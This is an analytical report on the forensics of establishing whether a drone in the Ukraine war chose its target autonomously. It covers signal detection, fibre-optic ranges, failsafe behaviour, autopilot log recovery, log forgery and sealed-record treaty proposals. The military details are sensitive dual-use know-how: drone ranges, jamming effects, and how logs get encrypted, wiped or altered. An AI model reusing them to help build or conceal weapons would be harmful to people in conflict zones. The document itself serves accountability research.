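Soldiers scan the radio spectrum for approaching drones, and a recording of such a scan can show that a drone was sending video. Receivers near the target mostly pick up the drone and not the pilot, whose transmitter may be many kilometres away behind a hill. The recording doesn't show that anyone received the video, since jamming or distance may have spoiled reception.

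The absence of a detected signal is much harder to interpret, because the drone may have been out of range. Over perfectly flat ground, a receiver at ground level has a line of sight of about 25 kilometres to a drone flying at 50 metres. Trees, buildings and hills can cut this to a small fraction.

The receiver may also have covered the wrong bands or the wrong kind of signal. UNIAN's *Russia has begun using new Molniya-13 attack drones* reports that Ukrainian systems for intercepting analogue video can't detect the Molniya-13, a Russian winged drone, because it sends its data digitally. A spectrum analyser, which measures radio energy without decoding a picture, might still register it. A drone on the mobile network is harder to pick out because it is one device among thousands, and a satellite terminal is harder to detect from the ground because it sends most of its signal upwards.

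Short transmissions are easy to miss. Suppose a receiver steps through ten bands, listening to each for one second, and a drone sends a still picture in half a second on one of them. The receiver will be listening to that band during some part of the transmission only about 15 percent of the time. One picture may be all an operator needs to pick out a parked truck, and the operator's reply could be even shorter.

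A fibre-guided drone sends no control signal by radio, so we would expect a receiver to pick up nothing even if a person had watched clear video and steered the drone through the fibre until impact. Radio silence alone is therefore poor evidence that nobody was in control, which matters for the group of six silent drones in the Zaporizhzhia case.

Before relying on the absence of a signal, an investigator should find out what else the receiver detected. If it picked up other drones of the same type that afternoon, from the same direction and at a similar distance, its failure to detect this one is some evidence that this one was not transmitting. If it detected nothing all day, it may have been broken.

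### How far a fibre can reach

Distance from the front can help rule out a fibre, but the range of fibre-guided drones has grown quickly. The Institute for the Study of War puts the reach of Russian models at about 7 kilometres in early spring 2025 and about 20 by that summer. By November 2026, 25 to 30 kilometres was ordinary. UA.News' *SkyForce has introduced its new Cronus and Hera fiber-optic FPV drones* lists lengths of 25 and 30 kilometres for a Ukrainian company's new models. In NV's *Russia deploys fiber-optic Molniya drones flying at 50 meters, immune to jamming* (2026), Beskrestnov gives up to 30 kilometres for fibre-guided Molniyas, which are cheap Russian winged drones.

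Some drones go further, including a Ukrainian model that Sutea says reaches about 40 kilometres. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s Ptashka smashes strike quadcopter records, flying on glass thread* describes a quadcopter with a 50-kilometre reel, which the defence ministry called a record for approved drones of its type. An expert in RUSI's *Fibre-optic drones reshaped the war in Ukraine* (2026) also says cables have reached 50 kilometres in some cases.

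*Chinese Company Sells Optical Fiber for Drones Up to 100 km* (Safronov, 2026) reports that the firm offers longer reels in Russia, of 70, 80 and 100 kilometres, the longest for about $4,515. Their sale doesn't prove that anyone has flown a drone to the end of one. The extra weight reduces speed, agility and payload, and the battery also limits range. The 25-kilometre SkyForce drone cruises at 60 kilometres an hour and stays up for at most 24 minutes, so its battery runs out at about the same distance as its fibre. At that speed, flying 100 kilometres would take an hour and 40 minutes. A winged drone with more endurance might be able to fly that far.

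As of late 2026, a fibre is a serious possibility for any attack within about 30 kilometres of ground that the attacker held. Between 30 and 50 kilometres it is less likely, and beyond 50 an investigator would want to see the reel before accepting that a fibre was used. These distances are measured along the drone's route, which may wind around air defences. They are shorter for earlier attacks, since a 20-kilometre fibre would have been remarkable in March 2025.

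Fibre also makes it possible for a person to control a drone that seems to act like a mine. The Institute for the Study of War describes Russian drones that land beside a road or on a roof, switch to low power and wait, in some cases for weeks, until an operator wakes them. A driver would see a drone rise from the verge and hit the next truck, but the operator may have been watching the road through the fibre, with no radio signal to detect.

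Trees and bushes can also snag a fibre and cut the operator off. The reel is on the drone and may keep unwinding after the fibre breaks further back, so fibre leading up to the crater doesn't prove that the link worked until impact. A break found later doesn't prove that the link failed before impact, because a tractor, for example, could have cut the fibre after the strike.

### What a drone does when the link fails

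Link loss is the moment at which the control link stops working. On a drone with a radio link, it usually goes like this:

1. The drone gets further from its pilot or closer to a jammer, and its receiver begins to miss packets of data.
2. The flight controller waits, typically for somewhere between half a second and a few seconds, in case the signal comes back.
3. It then starts its failsafe, a response that somebody chose before the flight.
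4. If the signal returns, the pilot can often take over again.

ArduPilot and PX4, free autopilot programs that many drone builders use, offer similar failsafes. The drone can fly back to its launch point, hold its position, land, or continue what it was doing. Returning makes sense for a camera drone, but the builder of an attack drone may prefer that it continue, because jamming could otherwise send the warhead back to the launch point.

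A drone that keeps flying after it loses its link may be heading to a preset point, following a truck that the operator had marked, or still searching for a target. It hits something in each case, so the lost link alone can't show who chose the target.

The failsafe setting is more useful when it conflicts with what the drone did. If the recovered settings show that the drone was set to return on link loss, but it flew on for 40 seconds and hit a truck, something must have overridden the failsafe. That was probably the companion computer, and the investigator can look for the code that did it. If the drone was set to land, it may have hit the truck by accident on its way down.

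Video and commands can also fail separately, since they usually use different bands and travel in opposite directions. According to Centrum.cz, ordinary drones often lost their video in the last tens of metres, when they dropped behind obstacles or came close to jammers, and the pilot then steered almost blind. A link failure two seconds before impact is therefore normal for a drone flown by a person.

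The weapon's mode log would be the best evidence of when the link was lost. Without it, the defenders' jamming records may help. A useful record shows when a crew switched on a jammer, where it was, which bands it covered and which way it pointed. If the drone took commands at 915 MHz and the crew was jamming only 5.8 GHz, the pilot probably lost the picture but could still steer. If the crew was jamming only satellite navigation, the control link may still have worked.

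Even a good record gives a period in which the pilot could have lost the connection, not an exact moment. A jammer switched on at 14:02:10 may have no effect until the drone is close enough for the jamming to drown out the pilot's signal, perhaps half a minute later. The jammer crew's clock may also differ from the clock on the security camera that filmed the impact. The investigator can narrow the period if other pilots lost drones nearby, or if a monitor recorded the drone's signal changing.

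### A worked example: 40 seconds and 1,000 metres

Suppose a drone flying at 25 metres per second loses its link 40 seconds before it hits a truck. It still has 25 × 40 = 1,000 metres to fly. If its camera can make out a truck only within 500 metres, the operator lost the picture too early to have chosen the truck through that camera.

Any of the several numbers behind this result could be wrong. The drone came within 500 metres of the truck 20 seconds before impact, so if the clocks were off by more than 20 seconds in the wrong direction, the operator could have seen the truck. The calculation also assumes the drone flew straight. If it circled for half of those 40 seconds, it may have been much closer to the truck when the link failed.

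The camera's range needs the most care, because it depends on the lens. In a picture 1,280 pixels wide, taken with a wide lens that covers 90 degrees, an 8-metre truck seen from the side is about 10 pixels long at 500 metres and 5 at 1,000, little more than a smudge. With a narrower lens that covers 30 degrees, it is about 19 pixels long at 1,000 metres. The operator could then have recognised it before the link failed, and the argument would fail. An investigator should identify the actual camera and lens and, if possible, film a similar truck with the same model. The test should include the video transmitter, since the operator may have had a worse picture than the onboard software.

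Even if the numbers are right, a person could have chosen the truck earlier, from another drone's picture. The Institute for the Study of War reports that Russian forces use reconnaissance drones to detect troop and equipment movements behind the front. An officer watching such a feed could have spotted the truck and sent its position to the attack drone's crew, who could have entered it as a fixed aim point. The crew could also have known from that feed that a smudge on the road 1,000 metres ahead was the truck, and marked it, if the tracker could follow something so small.

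The next step is therefore to look for the second drone. Radar operators, radio monitors or people on the ground may have noticed one in the hours before the attack. If there was none, the case for machine selection is stronger, although the truck's position could also have come from a satellite image or an informer. The case is stronger still if the truck was moving. At 10 metres per second a truck covers 400 metres in 40 seconds, so a drone heading for its old position would almost certainly have missed.

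### A drone with no way to receive commands

Kallenborn writes that if a recovered drone seems unable to receive remote input, that would be "a strong piece of evidence that it operated ...". He is right if "operated autonomously" means only that the drone flew by itself, but it doesn't follow that the drone chose its target.

If a drone has no receiver, modem, satellite terminal or fibre, an operator almost certainly didn't lock it on to its target. But we would expect such a drone with either machine selection or fixed aim, so finding one does little to show which was used. Ordinary Shaheds and many cruise missiles fly their whole route without taking commands, to a target that people chose before launch. Kallenborn makes a similar point about large groups of drones, which could be following preset GPS routes, but he doesn't apply it to a single wreck.

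A drone that carries a camera and a computer may still be flying to a target that a person chose. Russia's Chernika-2, a small flying-wing drone, reportedly uses visual navigation to reach a predetermined target, even under jamming. The Institute for the Study of War's description of the drone fits fixed aim. If someone recovered a Chernika-2 with no receiver, that would count in favour of autonomy under Kallenborn's test, although a person had picked the target before launch.

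A wreck of almost exactly this kind turned up in 2026. On 1 July the Ukrainian news site InternetUA relayed a post in which Beskrestnov said that a Molniya with no control antenna, only a camera and a computer, had attacked an important Ukrainian site. He took it as a sign that navigation, target search and attack were all becoming autonomous. He may be right about the trend, but an important site is usually a fixed place that a planner can find on a map, so this attack is just as consistent with a drone that navigated by camera to a preset point.

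It can also be hard to tell whether a drone has a link at all. In October 2026, flat panels turned up on downed Molniya-2 drones, with markings that resembled the logo of the company behind Rassvet. UNN's *Mysterious devices discovered on Russian "Molniya-2" drones* reports that some observers took them for satellite antennas. Beskrestnov disagreed because some of the panels were bent when they were fastened with cable ties, which could damage a conventional antenna. He thought the drones probably worked autonomously and had no other means of communication. Other experts noted that some antennas work when bent, though there was no evidence that Rassvet used them.

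The same panel could therefore mean a live satellite link or no link at all. In December, Defense Express' *Ukraine Finds Evidence russia Uses Rassvet Satellite Network for Military Drone Operations* reported that Ukrainian specialists had found satellite communications equipment inside a Molniya. The article doesn't connect this equipment with the disputed panels, so it doesn't show that Beskrestnov was wrong about them. Other Molniyas use fibre, so identifying a drone as a Molniya doesn't establish which link, if any, it had.

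Beskrestnov went further on 29 October, when he told Novyny.LIVE that Russian drones could already find and attack targets without an operator. He cited a drone launched from Crimea that found and attacked Ukrainian port facilities by itself. A port does not move, so a preset aim point would also explain that attack, unless he has evidence, such as code or flight data, that he did not give in the interview. He also said that Russian forces can task a drone with finding a railway line, following it until it detects a train, and attacking the locomotive. If a drone with no link hit a moving locomotive, a preset aim point would explain the hit only by a remarkable coincidence.

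## Reading the weapon's records, and the attacker's

Flight data could settle a claim like Beskrestnov's about the port, because a drone's in-flight log can show who chose the target and at what second. But drones vary widely in how much they record, and the explosion may destroy the log. The attacker often holds a second set of records on the ground but rarely shares them.

### Six records

An investigator would want six records from the weapon itself:

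| Record | What it should contain | What it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Mode log | Each control mode, when it began and what caused the change | Whether the drone was searching, following a lock or flying to a preset point |
| Link quality | Signal strength, lost data, whether video was going out | Whether a person could see the target at that moment |
| Detections | The label, position and confidence score of each candidate | Whether the software had found the target before the lock, and what else it could have picked |
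| Lock command | The object marked, the time and the sender | Who chose |
| Warhead arming | The time and the cause | Whether a person had one more decision to make |
| Steering | The positions or turns that the companion computer requested | Whether the drone flew towards a lock or towards stored coordinates |

The lock command is the most important entry, but only if it includes the sender. "Lock set, 14:02:36" could be the result of a person drawing a box on a screen or a program picking the highest score. Under fixed aim there may be no lock at all, and the steering record would lead to coordinates in a mission file that somebody loaded before launch.

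Checking the lock against the other records helps avoid misreading it. If the operator marked a truck one second after the software drew a box around it, the operator still chose the truck, but the detections might show that the software had offered only that one. If an "operator" lock appears ten seconds after the link failed, the log, the clocks or the label is wrong.

### What autopilots and companion computers write down

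Armies rarely publish their log formats, but the developers of the free autopilots ArduPilot and PX4 document theirs.

ArduPilot logs every mode change with the time, the new mode and a code for the reason, such as the pilot's radio transmitter, a command from a ground station, a lost radio signal or a low battery. But it gives the "ground station" code to mode changes that arrive over MAVLink, the message format that carries data between a drone, its ground station and its companion computer. A person at a laptop and a program on the drone can therefore produce the same code. Newer versions also log many MAVLink commands with numbers that identify the sending device, which should distinguish the two unless the builder gave both devices the same number.

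PX4 logs both the mode the drone is in and the mode the user last asked for. If the two differ, a failsafe has probably taken over. PX4 also logs the sender's number with each command.

Both autopilots log position, signal strength, the pilot's stick movements and the outputs to the motors. In both programs, "arming" means enabling the motors, so an entry that shows the drone armed at 13:51 does not refer to the warhead. If the builder wired the warhead's switch to one of the autopilot's outputs, the output record may show when that switch changed.

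When a companion computer steers the drone, ArduPilot is normally in Guided mode and PX4 in Offboard mode. The autopilot then follows the positions or speeds that the companion computer sends. Its log might show that the drone turned left at 14:02:36 because the companion computer requested it, but contain no record of a truck. The log can therefore establish that software steered the last stretch, but this happens with both machine selection and operator lock-on, so it doesn't show which one occurred.

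If the weapon recorded why it turned, the record is on the companion computer, and companion computers have no standard log. Mantas and Patsakis (2021), in *Who Watches the New Watchmen?*, a review of the problems in drone forensics, write that the computer's operating system may keep traces such as the flight scripts it ran and the data it sent to other devices. The developers decide whether it also saves detections. During testing, they need saved detections and video to find out why the software mistook a bus for a truck, so prototypes and weapons that change every few weeks seem more likely to hold them. The developers of a finished weapon may save nothing, since they don't expect to get it back.

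### Getting the records out

The order of work matters, because a careless early step can destroy what a later one needs. Roder, Choo and Le-Khac (2018), in *Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Forensic Investigation Process*, set out 20 steps for police examiners, which they tried on a DJI Phantom 3, a popular camera drone. Adapted to a weapon, the process goes roughly like this:

1. Make it safe. Bomb-disposal specialists deal with the warhead, the fuse and the battery before anyone touches the electronics. Someone also has to block radio signals, for example with a metal-lined Faraday box, in case the owner can still change or wipe the data remotely.
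2. Document custody. Whoever recovers the drone writes down where, when and from whom they got it, seals it in a numbered container and photographs it from all sides. Everyone who later takes charge of it signs for it.
3. Copy the memory. The examiner finds every place where the drone stores data, including sealed memory cards inside the body, and copies each one bit by bit through a device that blocks writing.
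4. Verify the copy. The examiner computes a hash of the original and of the copy. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code. If the two match, the copy is exact, and all further work uses the copy.
5. Align the clocks.
6. Interpret the entries, using the documentation for the software version that was on the drone.

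Many drones have no screen, and some keep data in memory that an examiner can reach only by switching the drone on. Roder and colleagues warn that switching it on may change data without the examiner noticing, and that two such examinations are unlikely to give the same result. In their 2017 study of the Phantom III, *DROP (DRone Open source Parser) your drone*, Clark, Meffert and colleagues found that the drone created a new log file each time it started up and could delete old ones if its storage was full. They recommended taking the drone apart and removing the memory card.

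To align the clocks, an examiner first has to match the autopilot's log to real time, because an autopilot usually counts microseconds since it was switched on. The satellite receiver normally provides the reference, but satellite navigation time runs 18 seconds ahead of civil time because it ignores leap seconds. Forgetting the conversion causes an error almost as large as the 20 seconds that would have overturned the worked example in the previous section. If jamming blocked satellite signals for the whole flight, the examiner needs an event that appears in two records, such as an impact that registers as a jolt in the drone's motion sensors and a flash on a security camera. The companion computer has its own clock, which may have started at the wrong date. A message that both computers logged, such as a mode change, can be used to align its log with the autopilot's.

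### How it goes wrong

Encryption is the most obvious obstacle. PX4's documentation explains how to encrypt flight logs, and Nvidia's explains how to encrypt a Jetson's drive with a key tied to the module. The drive then cannot be read in any other computer, and if the module burnt, the key is lost. Builders do not always use encryption, and the module in the Zaporizhzhia case was reportedly unencrypted. *Insights to the Forensic Investigation of a Custom Built UAV* (Kumar and Kothari, 2023) also lists encryption of the drone's radio messages as a difficulty, so someone who recorded the signal during the flight may not be able to read it later.

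An attack drone also destroys itself when its attack succeeds, and some may carry a small charge or a program that wipes the drive if they miss. Mantas and Patsakis note that evidence lost on the drone may survive on another device, such as the ground station. That helps police, who can search a suspect's home, far more than it helps someone examining a crater across a front line from the attacker.

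Even an intact drive may be missing the last seconds before impact. A Jetson normally runs Linux, which by default can hold newly written data in working memory for up to about half a minute before saving it to the drive, and any unsaved data is lost when the power goes. If the drone locked on to a truck 12 seconds before impact, the drive may have a record of the search but not of the lock-on. Developers can make the program save each entry immediately, but they have to think to do it.

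The builder may also have turned logging off. Kumar and Kothari suggest checking the satellite receiver, which often has some memory of its own and can store positions even when the flight controller logs nothing. These positions could show that the drone circled over a road for six minutes before diving, which would be evidence against a preset aim point but would not show whether a program or a pilot was searching for the target.

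Finally, somebody may have altered or planted the files. The army that recovers a wreck often wants a particular answer, and so does the army that built it, which could have loaded a false log before launch. A matching hash shows only that nobody changed the data after the first hash was computed, so it helps to compute that hash early, in front of someone neither side employs. After that, the best check is whether independent records agree. To add a false lock by the software, a forger must also make the autopilot's steering, the satellite receiver's positions, any saved video and the place where the wreck fell agree with it. It is much easier to change only the record of whether the software or a person set a real lock.

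### What researchers have recovered from drones

Clark and colleagues decoded encrypted log files from the Phantom III, a commercial drone, along with files from the phone that controlled it. They obtained positions, battery data and flight times, and matched the two sets of files well enough to link a user to a particular drone. Kumar and Kothari's survey covers examinations of DJI, Bebop and Syma drones that yielded locations, pictures, videos, flight paths and ownership information.

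Drone models store their data in different places. Roder and colleagues note that the DJI Phantom 4 has one removable card for media and another for flight logs, which include motor speeds. The Yuneec Typhoon H keeps its flight log on the ground station, so someone who had only the drone would not have the log.

Custom-built drones are more like the weapons used in Ukraine. They have no manufacturer with a customer database, and their builders can change the software. Kumar and Kothari worked through a simulated case with such a drone to reconstruct its flight path and origin and recover flight data and media files. Mantas and Patsakis had earlier written a tool that extracts MAVLink data from any model of drone running ArduPilot. They consider simple radio-controlled aircraft hardly worth examining, because these have little more than a board that turns the pilot's signal into motor speeds.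 That may be slightly too pessimistic for attack quadcopters, because Betaflight, a popular program for such boards, can log stick movements and motor outputs if the board has memory for it.

These researchers wanted to know where a drone had flown, what it had filmed and who owned it. They worked mostly with intact or lightly damaged machines, and none of them had to establish who chose a target. Their results are good evidence that flight logs survive and can be read, but they only weakly support expecting the same of a target-lock record.

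### Two invented logs

The following two logs are invented and describe the same flight by a drone whose settings let either the operator or the software lock onto a target.

Invented log A:

```
14:02:07.1  MODE    search     cause=mission step 4
14:02:31.6  DETECT  truck #17 score 0.81, truck #18 score 0.64
14:02:33.0  LINK    quality 74%, video on
14:02:36.4  LOCK    truck #17  source=operator
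14:02:36.5  MODE    terminal   cause=lock set
14:02:41.9  LINK    lost
14:02:43.0  ARM     warhead    cause=range under 150 m
14:02:49.0  END     last entry
```

Invented log B:

```
14:02:07.1  MODE    search     cause=mission step 4
14:02:31.6  DETECT  truck #17 score 0.81, truck #18 score 0.64
14:02:33.0  LINK    quality 74%, video on
14:02:36.4  LOCK    truck #17  source=software
14:02:36.5  MODE    terminal   cause=lock set
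14:02:41.9  LINK    lost
14:02:43.0  ARM     warhead    cause=range under 150 m
14:02:49.0  END     last entry
```

Log A records an operator lock-on, and log B records an autonomous engagement. The two drones carried the same camera, Jetson, recognition model, class list, code and settings. They followed the same path, hit the same truck at the same speed and left the same fragments. Tests for a control link would not distinguish them either, because in both cases the link worked at lock-on and failed five and a half seconds later. A nearby radio monitor would have recorded the same video signal from both.

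If the developers had left out the "source" field, the logs would be identical too. Somebody could also turn one log into the other by overwriting eight letters, without changing the file's size. If Linux had saved nothing after 14:02:36.0, the investigator would have a search, two detections and a good link, all consistent with either account.

The operator's console offers an independent check. If it kept a complete log, that log should contain a lock command at about 14:02:36 in the first case and none in the second.

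### When the attacker opens its records

Mantas and Patsakis consider the ground station especially valuable, because it holds most of the flight data and can link the flight to a person. An army may also have the recorded video, the mission file, the launch order and the crew's messages. In some weapons, the choice of target may happen away from the drone. Sari observes in EJIL: Talk! that in a networked system one node may find a candidate target, another may validate it and a third may attack it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. Even a perfectly preserved drone from such a system might hold only an instruction from elsewhere.

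Militaries have examined such records after some of their worst mistakes. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people on board. The captain gave the order, so a person chose that target, but it was harder to establish what the crew had seen beforehand. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's investigation compared the crew's statements with tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system, which had recorded its radar tracks and the identification codes that aircraft transmit.

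Several men remembered the aircraft descending towards the ship and gaining speed, as an attacker might, but the tapes showed it climbing continuously from take-off. Crew members also reported a military identification code they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, but the tapes contained only the airliner's civilian code. Fogarty thought the operator's equipment may have picked up the military code from another aircraft at the airfield. He attributed the false reports of descent to stress and to the men unconsciously fitting the data to an attack they already expected. The Pentagon's first public account, on the day of the shootdown, had also described a descending aircraft.

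The tapes recorded only what the system had received, so the investigators still needed interviews to work out why sailors had read their screens so differently. But several witnesses were sincere and still wrong about something as simple as whether an aircraft was going up or down. A drone operator's memory of marking a truck, or of the drone going for it unprompted, should be checked against the records too.

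In March 2003 an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning from Iraq, killing its crew of two. The Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry, which reported in 2004, found that the system had used very broad criteria and classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence. They remembered firing at a missile, which is what their screen had shown. Engineers had checked the Tornado's identification transponder before engine start, but the board found no evidence that it had answered any interrogation during the flight.

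A log of that attack would correctly list a person as the one who fired, although that person relied on a label supplied by the software. The next shootdown is harder to classify. On 2 April a Patriot destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after mistaking the jet for an Iraqi ballistic missile. Paul Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the order was only to bring the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired once they were ready. A log would show a human command just before the launch, and only the entry for the mode would show that nobody had ordered an attack.

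In each of these cases the armed forces on the attacking side, or an ally, ran the inquiry and decided how much to publish. Outsiders can't make an army that denies the attack do the same. There may also be no record. The US General Accounting Office reported in 1992 that American commanders in the Gulf War had avoided using the Patriot's data recorders because they feared the recorders might shut the system down.

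### Sealing the record in advance

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Gubrud and Altmann tried to solve this for a treaty that would ban autonomous attacks but allow remotely controlled ones. The two physicists, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, thought it virtually impossible to verify that a weapon's software contained no autonomous option. Because such an option might be added by changing only the software, they proposed to verify attacks afterwards.

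When an operator orders an attack, the console would save a slice of data ending with the command. It would include the video on the operator's screen, the commands, codes for the operator and the responsible commander, and perhaps a film of the operator's hands on the controls. The state would keep this record. A device called a "glass box", because its hardware and software would be public, would compute a hash of the record and store it with the time. Inspectors from a treaty organisation would collect the hashes on regular visits.

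The hashes would be useless to an enemy, since nobody can reconstruct the video from them. But if someone later questioned an attack, the organisation could ask the state for the record and recompute its hash to see whether anybody had changed the record. A second glass box, on the weapon, would note the moment of firing and receive the console's code over the link. The console's time stamp would have to be earlier than the weapon's, or the operator's command could not have caused the shot.

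The records would need little storage. A common type of hash takes 32 bytes and a time stamp takes 8, so the hashes and time stamps for a million attacks would fit into 40 megabytes.

A hash protects a record only after it is sealed. If a state let its weapon choose its own target, then had a program send the command from the console with stock footage of somebody's hands, it would get a valid seal on a false record. The film, the keys and the operator codes make such a forgery more difficult but don't rule it out. Gubrud and Altmann concede that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave the command, and they present the design as initial thinking.

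The design also fits the drones of 2013 better than today's. It assumes a weapon that fires a missile or a gun and then returns to base, where inspectors can read its glass box. A loitering munition destroys its box when it explodes. The console could send its code at the moment of the lock instead, but jamming may cut the link before the code gets through. The organisation would also have to register every remotely operated weapon and inspect the boxes periodically, which is conceivable for a few thousand large drones but hard to imagine for armies that use hundreds of thousands of small ones. Unregistered drones and broken boxes would leave no code, so a missing code would raise suspicion but prove little.

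Gubrud and Altmann, in *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, argue that such measures, together with routine inspections and states' own intelligence, should make violations not worth the risk. That may be true of states that have accepted the inspections, but most of the difficulty is getting them to accept. An army could adopt a simpler version without a treaty by sealing its own console logs and depositing the hashes with a neutral body. It could then show that it had not rewritten a record after an accusation, though it could still withhold any record that incriminated it.

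### What the treaty drafts require

The United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons (the CCW GGE on LAWS) has never come close to requiring sealed records. The December 2025 draft it circulated obliged states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents that may have violated the laws of war. It said states should promote accountability by providing understandable controls, guidance and training. It did not ask them to log engagements. Arguably, nobody can investigate a drone strike effectively without a log, so the duty to investigate implies a duty to record. But the mechanisms were internal, so they would not directly help an outside investigator.

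In September the group cut the wording on traceability, along with references to predictability, reliability and explainability. Some delegations had been pleased with the traceability wording. In one automatic United Nations transcript, a delegate welcomes the introduction of "predictability, explainability and traceability" as a basis for meaningful human control. In another, a delegate lists traceability among the prerequisites the delegation considers particularly important. Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text, but does not attribute these deletions to either country. According to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, the United States wanted flexibility, including on how the text treated human judgment.

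The loss may be smaller than it looks. The US Department of Defense has listed "traceable" among its principles for military AI since 2020, but the term refers mainly to auditable methods, data sources and design documents. An army could meet that standard without saving a single lock command. Either way, the adopted text apparently does not require an army to log an engagement or show the log to anybody.

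The Review Conference of November 2026 did not fill the gap and gave the group two more years to work on an instrument. A month earlier, in a United Nations General Assembly committee, 163 states had called for negotiations, A News reports. In Geneva, around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed that approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. A proposal by Brazil, Austria and five other countries to open formal negotiations failed.

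The group could still draft the instrument to require that engagement records be kept. But the convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block that requirement.

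## What timing, numbers and video can add

When an attacker withholds its logs, outsiders still have what they saw and filmed of the attack. Kallenborn suggests that speed may reveal that a weapon is autonomous, because software can respond far more quickly than a person. If a drone turns towards a truck before anyone could have seen the truck, decided to attack it and sent a command, no person chose that truck after it came into view.

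To use this argument, an investigator has to know the shortest time a person could have needed and how long the drone actually took.

### The shortest time a person could need

The picture has to reach the operator, who has to react and send a command back before the drone can start turning. Good short-range video links add about 0.03 seconds. *Human-Piloted Drone Racing* (2021) reports an average of 0.22 seconds between an eye movement and the matching steering command among 21 experienced racing pilots. A fast radio link delivers that command in roughly 0.01 seconds. Zhao and Allison (2018), in *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter*, note that some delay always separates a command from the moment the pilot sees the finished movement. A small quadcopter might need 0.1 seconds to tilt enough for the movement to show on camera, and a winged drone might need longer.

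Software on the drone doesn't need the radio link. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes a new picture every 0.03 seconds, and a Jetson can run a small recognition model on each picture in about the same time.

| Step | Fast person | Fast software |
|---|---|---|
| Picture arrives | 0.03 s | 0.03 s |
| Reaction or recognition | 0.22 s | 0.03 s |
| Command reaches the autopilot | 0.01 s | 0.01 s |
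| Drone visibly starts to turn | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Total | 0.36 s | 0.17 s |

Most operators would take much longer than 0.36 seconds. The racing pilots already knew what they were looking for, and the timing started only when their eyes moved. Choosing between options also adds time. In 1885 the psychologist Julius Merkel found that people took about 0.19 seconds to respond when one signal was possible, about 0.32 with two and more than 0.6 with ten. A satellite or mobile link can add several tenths of a second, and putting a cursor on a truck takes longer than pushing a stick.

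But 0.22 seconds is an average, so some reactions were faster. To rule out every person, an investigator has to allow for the quickest one, so 0.3 seconds is a safer limit for the total than 0.36.

Software is also often slower than the table suggests. Many developers make the program wait until it has found the same object in several frames, so that the weapon doesn't dive on a shadow. Waiting for five frames instead of one brings the total to about 0.3 seconds, which a very quick pilot can match.

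### One clip, frame by frame

Suppose a security camera recording 30 frames a second films a truck coming out from behind a barn. The front of the truck appears in frame 412, and the drone starts to bank towards it in frame 420. That is a gap of eight frames, or 0.27 seconds, which is under the limit.

Each event happened somewhere between two frames, so the true interval could be one frame longer or shorter than the measured one. The drone is also only a few pixels wide, and two careful analysts could easily disagree by three frames about when it began to bank. With both errors, the interval is between 4 and 12 frames, or 0.13 to 0.40 seconds, and at the longer end a quick pilot could have made the turn.

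The analyst can count at most five frames if the whole range is to stay within 0.3 seconds, and the fastest software in the table needs about five. On ordinary footage, then, the test can only just succeed, and only against a program that barely checks its detections. A camera recording 120 frames a second would help a lot, but few security cameras are that fast.

A video clip may run at the wrong speed, because phones and websites drop or repeat frames and editors speed things up. Investigators can check the speed by timing a falling object. A grenade dropped from 20 metres, for example, should take about two seconds to land.

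### What a fast turn leaves open

Suppose the analyst does establish that the drone turned 0.15 seconds after the truck came into the security camera's view. The drone may have seen the truck much earlier. If it was 50 metres up and 200 metres from an 8-metre barn, it could see the top of a 3-metre truck over the roof whenever the truck was more than about 24 metres behind the barn. The operator might already have been watching the truck for a minute.

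Another drone might also have been watching. In TWZ's *Inside Ukraine’s AI-Enabled Drone Campaign Targeting Russian Logistics Deep Behind The Lines*, an officer of Ukraine's Azov corps described attacks in which one drone observes the target and another hits it. An operator who had seen the truck disappear behind the barn could have started the turn in anticipation. Racing pilots similarly look at the next gate up to 1.5 seconds before they reach it.

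Terminal guidance can also produce a fast turn towards a target that a person chose, if the software finds a marked truck again when it comes out from behind a barn. Video of the turn then shows only that software was steering. To prove that the weapon chose the target, an investigator has to show that nobody could have seen or marked the truck beforehand.

### Slow attacks

Published attacks are usually not close to these limits. Ukraine uses the Hornet, a winged attack drone made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, against trucks far behind the front. It can strike at 200 kilometres an hour, or about 56 metres a second. According to Militarnyi's *American Hornet*, its cameras typically acquire a target at 300 to 500 metres, a distance the drone covers in 5.4 to 9 seconds at that speed. An operator who loses a second to the satellite link and needs two more to place a cursor still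 has time to choose the truck.

An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* seems to claim too much when he says that software target selection is visible in practically every video of Ukrainian drones striking Russian supplies at long range. He explains that an operator may be too far away or unable to react within fractions of a second. That could be true of the last moments, when terminal guidance takes over, but it does little to show whether software or the operator picked a truck that had been in view for several seconds.

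A slow attack doesn't show that a person chose the target, either. Software can keep the weapon circling until a truck scores above the recognition threshold, or have it follow a truck for a minute to get a better view. The developers may also have built in a pause so that an operator can call the attack off.

### Many drones, few operators

The number of drones works as evidence in much the same way as speed. Kallenborn thinks it unlikely that individual operators control every drone when an army uses hundreds at once, unless the drones are following preset routes. Drone light shows fit this exception, since one computer flies thousands of drones along paths planned in advance and no drone chooses anything.

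The total number of drones matters less than how many were attacking at the same moment. In *How U.S.-made AI Hornet drones paralyze Russian logistics on Pokrovsk front* (Okunev), two Ukrainian operators describe launching Hornets one after another, so that the next is flying or ready to launch when the last one hits. If each attack needs one minute of an operator's attention, one person can choose 60 targets in an hour. But if 40 drones dive on 40 trucks within ten seconds, five operators would have only 1.25 seconds each per truck. That isn't enough time to choose each target, though they could have marked the trucks earlier.

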